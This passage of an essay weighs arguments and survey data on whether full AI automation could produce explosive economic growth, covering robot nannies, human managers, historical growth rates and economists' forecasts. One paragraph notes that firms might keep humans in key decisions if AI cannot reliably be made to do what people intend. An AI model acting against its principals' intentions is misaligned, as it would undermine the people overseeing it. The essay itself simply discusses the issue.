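Besiroglu replies that engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at about the same time. They would learn less from each launch than if they redesigned the rocket in between, but a rich economy could afford the waste. Better experiments and simulations would also save time. Clancy calls many of these replies speculative, and thinks most of the ways the unknowns could turn out would not lead to explosive growth.

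Full automation would remove some of the obstacles on Clancy's list, including the possibility that robots never become good enough, but waiting times and legal requirements would remain. To keep growth low, these would have to cover a large part of the economy and last for decades. Besiroglu puts the necessary share at 25% of tasks or more. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the obstacles are linked, because AI able to get round one would probably get round others. If so, a long list of obstacles is less of a threat to growth than it would be if they were independent, but many of them could also prove hard to overcome at the same time.

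### Would people insist on human nannies?

People might still pay for human work that a machine could do better. Shulman discusses the prediction that nobody will ever want a robot nanny, which he tentatively attributes to Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. He imagines a robot that is awake all night, has learned from millions of children and can give expert medical care in an emergency. Parents could adjust how strongly the child bonds with it. He thinks most people who reject robot nannies are picturing today's machines.

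Shulman also argues that if incomes are about equal, people have to work for about an hour to hire someone else for an hour. Parents who wanted a human nanny around the clock would have to do a similar amount of work themselves, perhaps looking after someone else's children, and would get worse care than a robot offers for almost nothing. He jokes that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could take turns serving each other dinner, but billionaires do not spend their fortunes that way.

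The argument fails when incomes are unequal. Someone with a hundred times a nanny's income receives enough in 36 seconds to pay for an hour of care. Under full automation, the richest people would also live mainly off their assets, so they could hire human servants without giving up any leisure.

Whether anyone would take the job depends on how wealth is distributed. Shulman expects democracies to share out the revenue from land and natural resources. In his example, a typical person might be able to earn $500,000 a year in wages but receive $100 million from redistribution. Few people in that position would look after a stranger's child for an ordinary wage. In an oligarchy, many people might have only their company and attention to sell, and rich people could buy a lot of both.

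Even then, the spending would partly undo the inequality. Suppose 1% of people own everything and the other 99% live on wages from human services. If those services take half of all spending, each owner still receives 99 times as much as each worker. If the services take 99%, owners and workers receive the same, and Shulman's argument applies again. Inequality could therefore support a large market for human services, but not one that takes nearly all spending.

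A large market for human work might still slow growth. Some people want a human because the person is human, and better robots wouldn't change their minds. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of chess, where people still watch human champions although computers play better. They guess that people would insist on humans for 5–10% of today's tasks. With σ at about 0.7, their preferred value, output could still rise by a factor of 3,000 to 36,000. In their pessimistic case, where people insist on humans for 25% of tasks and σ is one-third, output rises eightfold, which is enough for explosive growth if it happens within about eight years. They consider it "very unlikely" that this preference would block explosive growth, which seems right unless σ is very low or the change is slow.

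### Would people keep the final say?

Companies might let AI do the work but keep human managers, whose slow decisions would limit growth. Shulman thinks competition would prevent this. Managers are expensive and their decisions matter, so replacing them would be among the most profitable uses of AI, and firms that refused could go bankrupt. If the law required a human decision, he expects someone would sign whatever the AI recommended, as chief executives and politicians already sign documents written by their staff.

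That is plausible where the requirement is a formality. A government serious about human control could require a real review, which would take time. Firms might also want a real review for their own protection. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if developers cannot make AI reliably do what people intend, companies may choose to keep people in key decisions. They judge this, too, "unlikely" to block explosive growth, but say it plausibly could if it left a quarter of tasks to people and σ was about one-third. Competition would not push firms to replace their managers with AI they had good reason to distrust, because the first firm to do so would suffer from its mistakes.

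## Does the historical record count against Shulman, and has he explained economists' doubts?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Over that time, people electrified their homes and factories and invented the aeroplane, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. In the parts of his essay that Conversable Economist quotes, Charles Jones points out that none of these advances seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. They still mattered enormously, since growth of 2% a year makes people about twenty times richer in 150 years.

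Jones adds that many of these inventions automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments. New technology has therefore long helped people discover more technology, yet growth has stayed at 2%. His slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the possibility that growth would have slowed without the great inventions, and that AI is just the latest one needed to keep it from slowing. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

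Computers are the closest precedent for AI. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but Jones notes that its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin similarly asked, if AI is going to transform the economy in the 2030s or 2040s, shouldn't growth have been rising for decades as computers improved? Instead, growth has been flat or falling for about 50 years.

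### Growth over thousands of years

Shulman replies that 150 years is a short record. World output once took about a thousand years to double, and now takes a couple of decades. Annual growth has therefore risen fiftyfold, from about 0.07% to about 3.5%. Another fiftyfold increase would cut the doubling time to about five months. Shulman does not make this calculation, but it shows that his forecast is similar in scale to changes that have already happened.

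Whether such a change could happen again depends on why growth sped up. In the models Shulman cites, a larger population produced more ideas, and better technology then supported a larger population. But human populations can grow only so fast, and birth rates fell as countries became rich, so extra output stopped producing many extra workers. This could explain both why growth accelerated over thousands of years and why it has been steady in the United States since the 1870s. Full automation would restore the link between output and workers.

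If that explanation is right, 2% growth is normal for an economy that cannot manufacture workers, but a poor guide to growth in one that can. But the long historical record is weak evidence for the explanation, because it contains only a few great accelerations, mainly those that came with farming and industry, and estimates of ancient output are rough.

Shulman also gives examples of fast expansion within the modern economy. One maize seed yields hundreds of seeds in a season, so a new breed could replace all the world's maize in about a year. American arms production grew very quickly in the Second World War. But like Tesla's growth, these examples relied on what the rest of the economy already had. The new maize would grow in existing fields, and arms production drew workers and materials from civilian industry.

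Steady 2% growth so far does not rule out an explosion later, but it is a reason to doubt that partial automation will cause one quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks ordinary for 75 years even if machines eventually take over every task.

### Why have computers not raised growth?

Shulman says that computers have done only a small portion of the economy's tasks. People once worked as "computers", doing calculations by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but it is not worth billions of times those people's wages, because the other things the economy needed did not increase with it. When a country's population doubles, by contrast, it has twice as many people for every kind of job, and output can double once there are enough machines and buildings for them.

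He estimates that each doubling of computation has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or 15%. At that rate, a billion times as much computation brings in only about 64 times as much revenue.

Shulman's explanation is nearly the same as Jones's, which is that weak links limited what faster computers could add. Both men think computers did little for growth because people still had to do most of the work, so the history of computing cannot settle their disagreement about how long machines will take to learn the remaining tasks.

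Shulman adds that until recently the world had very little computation compared with what human brains supply. If one H100 chip matches one brain, adding 10 million chips to a world of 8 billion people raises the total by only about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm. Software was also less efficient, and he says some newer programs match older ones with a hundredth of the computation.

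The same arithmetic suggests that economic growth could take a while to speed up even after the software is good enough. If chip makers produced 10 million such chips in the first year and doubled production every year, the chips would match the world's brains in the tenth year. Better software would shorten the wait, as would the chips' ability to work around the clock. A different estimate of the brain's computing power could move the date by several years either way.

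Shulman's explanation is testable because it implies that computation should become more valuable as AI learns more tasks. He expects each doubling of computation to go from yielding a fifth of a doubling in revenue to yielding a full doubling or more. He would look wrong if AI could do most jobs and chips were plentiful, but extra computation still brought in little extra revenue.

The data so far are mixed. A chart in Jones's slides shows information technology at roughly 3% to 4.5% of US value added between 1985 and 2025. He says computers are everywhere but rapid price declines dominate, which fits the old pattern. AI chips look different, because TSMC's revenue from them tripled in 2024. Under the one-fifth rule, that would have required 243 times as much computation, far more than one year's growth in chip production could supply. Revenue from AI chips has therefore grown much faster,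 relative to computation, than the rule implies. Shulman predicted this, but AI chips are only part of the industry, and some of the money may have come from spending on other computers. Chip sales also reflect what buyers hope to earn from AI, which may be more than AI adds to the economy.

### Shulman's diagnosis of economists

Shulman asks about AI that can do every job, but he thinks many economists picture something closer to today's AI, such as a system that writes well but cannot control a robot. He says several capable economists told him explosive growth was impossible, then turned out to be assuming that AI would fail at many jobs. Some of them changed their views considerably after thinking about AI that could do every job. Others, he says, often reply that such AI is too different from current technology to be interesting.

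He also thinks economists rely too much on recent decades and on the modest effects of computers. They have spent a long time correcting false alarms about automation. John Maynard Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they did, and governments considered setting up commissions on the threat to jobs. Economics teachers tell new students every year that people who lose their jobs to machines can move to other work. Shulman suspects that this has left economists with an "allergic reaction" to the idea of machines that can do everything. The lesson is correct for partial automation, because displaced workers can do things that machines cannot, but full automation would leave no such work.

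Wiblin, who trained as an economist, says he has often met this reaction. Still, much of Shulman's evidence comes from conversations, and a psychological explanation for a belief does not show that the belief is false. His diagnosis also leaves out a good reason for caution. As AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* points out, growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented. Economists have checked their models only against economies that grew far more slowly. An economist could understand Shulman's assumption and still doubt what the models imply at such growth rates.

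Estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth depend heavily on the question asked, as two from 2024 show. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or roughly 0.7% over a decade. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, he was estimating the effect of realistic near-term adoption, and found that most of the tasks AI could then affect were low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Anton Korinek modelled an economy in which AI surpasses the vast majority of workers, and found that productivity growth could exceed 18% a year.

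Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points may have been reasonable for the AI of 2024, but it depends on how many tasks AI can do, and Shulman assumes AI can do all of them. Anyone who cites the figure as evidence against explosive growth under full automation is making the mistake Shulman describes. Acemoglu did not make that mistake himself, because he was not forecasting growth under full automation.

### What do economists forecast if AI advances rapidly?

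If economists doubt explosive growth mainly because they picture weak AI, a description of much stronger AI should raise their forecasts a lot. A survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026 comes close to testing this. They questioned the 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on average on the survey, which covered many topics besides growth, so their answers were not the "off-the-cuff" replies that Shulman complains about.

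Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
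- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Each respondent gave the probability of each scenario and then forecast US growth. The growth figures below are median forecasts of the average annual rate in 2045–2049, and the probabilities are averages.

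| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. But their median growth forecast rose by only one percentage point when they assumed rapid progress, and the AI experts' median was also far below the 30% threshold. These results count against the idea that economists are sceptical only because they refuse to imagine powerful AI.

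The economists' most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. So Shulman is right that economists lean heavily on recent history, although many also gave a reason why it might repeat.

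In response to the argument about slow adoption, Wiblin suggests that companies adopt AI slowly now because human managers have to work out how to use it. Once AI can manage a company better than people can, the company could let AI plan its own introduction, and adoption might suddenly speed up. Shulman called this "very important". It would matter in the rapid scenario, where AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, but only if owners were willing to give AI that authority.

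### Were they imagining full automation?

An economist could forecast 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and much more under full automation, because the scenario does not cover every task and respondents could assume that regulation or social norms would delay adoption.

That explains only part of the low forecasts. The scenario describes AI in 2030, but the forecasts in the table are for 2044 or later. If AI surpassed people at most tasks in 2030, it might well be able to do all of them 14 years later. To forecast 3.5%, an economist would have to expect that AI would stop improving, that firms would adopt it slowly, or that even very capable AI would add little to growth.

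Their other forecasts suggest that most of them imagined an economy that still depended on human workers. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. White-collar jobs would still make up about a fifth of the labour force, even though AI would have surpassed all paralegals, clerks and freelance programmers 20 years earlier. Slow adoption or new kinds of work might explain these forecasts, but an economy with this many workers is not fully automated.

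The written answers also give Shulman some support. When respondents departed from a scenario's description, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics. Shulman had said that people leave out robots in this way. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have pulled forecasts towards those figures.

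### What do the economists disagree about?

In 2025 Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a range of possible outcomes to each economist's answers, then broke down the total variation by source. For growth in 2050, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 19.4% of the variation, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

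This result follows partly from the low forecasts themselves. If an economist expects growth of 2% after slow progress and 3.5% after rapid progress, changing the odds of rapid progress hardly affects the overall forecast. If growth reached 100% in one scenario, even a small disagreement about its probability would change the forecast a great deal. The result describes only how these economists think about these three scenarios, so disagreement about whether full automation will ever arrive could still be important.

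Shulman expected economists to take advanced AI more seriously as the technology improved. A second panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, offers little support for this. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2030. The panels had different members, so this is only weak evidence that news about AI leaves growth forecasts unchanged.

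### Do AI researchers expect explosive growth?

Shulman describes a "pretty dramatic gulf" between economists and AI scientists. He says surveys show AI scientists are fairly open to explosive growth once machines automate research and manufacturing. One large survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. That forecast is about AI's abilities, so someone could agree with it and still expect slow growth.

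The second panel in 2026 allows a more direct comparison, because it included 51 computer scientists. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 after rapid progress was 5.5%, compared with 4.0% for the economists on the same panel. The 1.5-point gap is small, and both forecasts are much closer to today's growth than to 30%.

The two groups differ more at the optimistic end than at the median. A quarter of the computer scientists gave a central forecast of 10% or more, while the most optimistic quarter of economists started at 5.6%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, reports that they are divided over whether AI could improve itself in an accelerating loop. Shulman is therefore right that AI researchers are more likely than economists to expect very fast growth, but most of the computer scientists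 on the panel did not expect it either, even after rapid progress.
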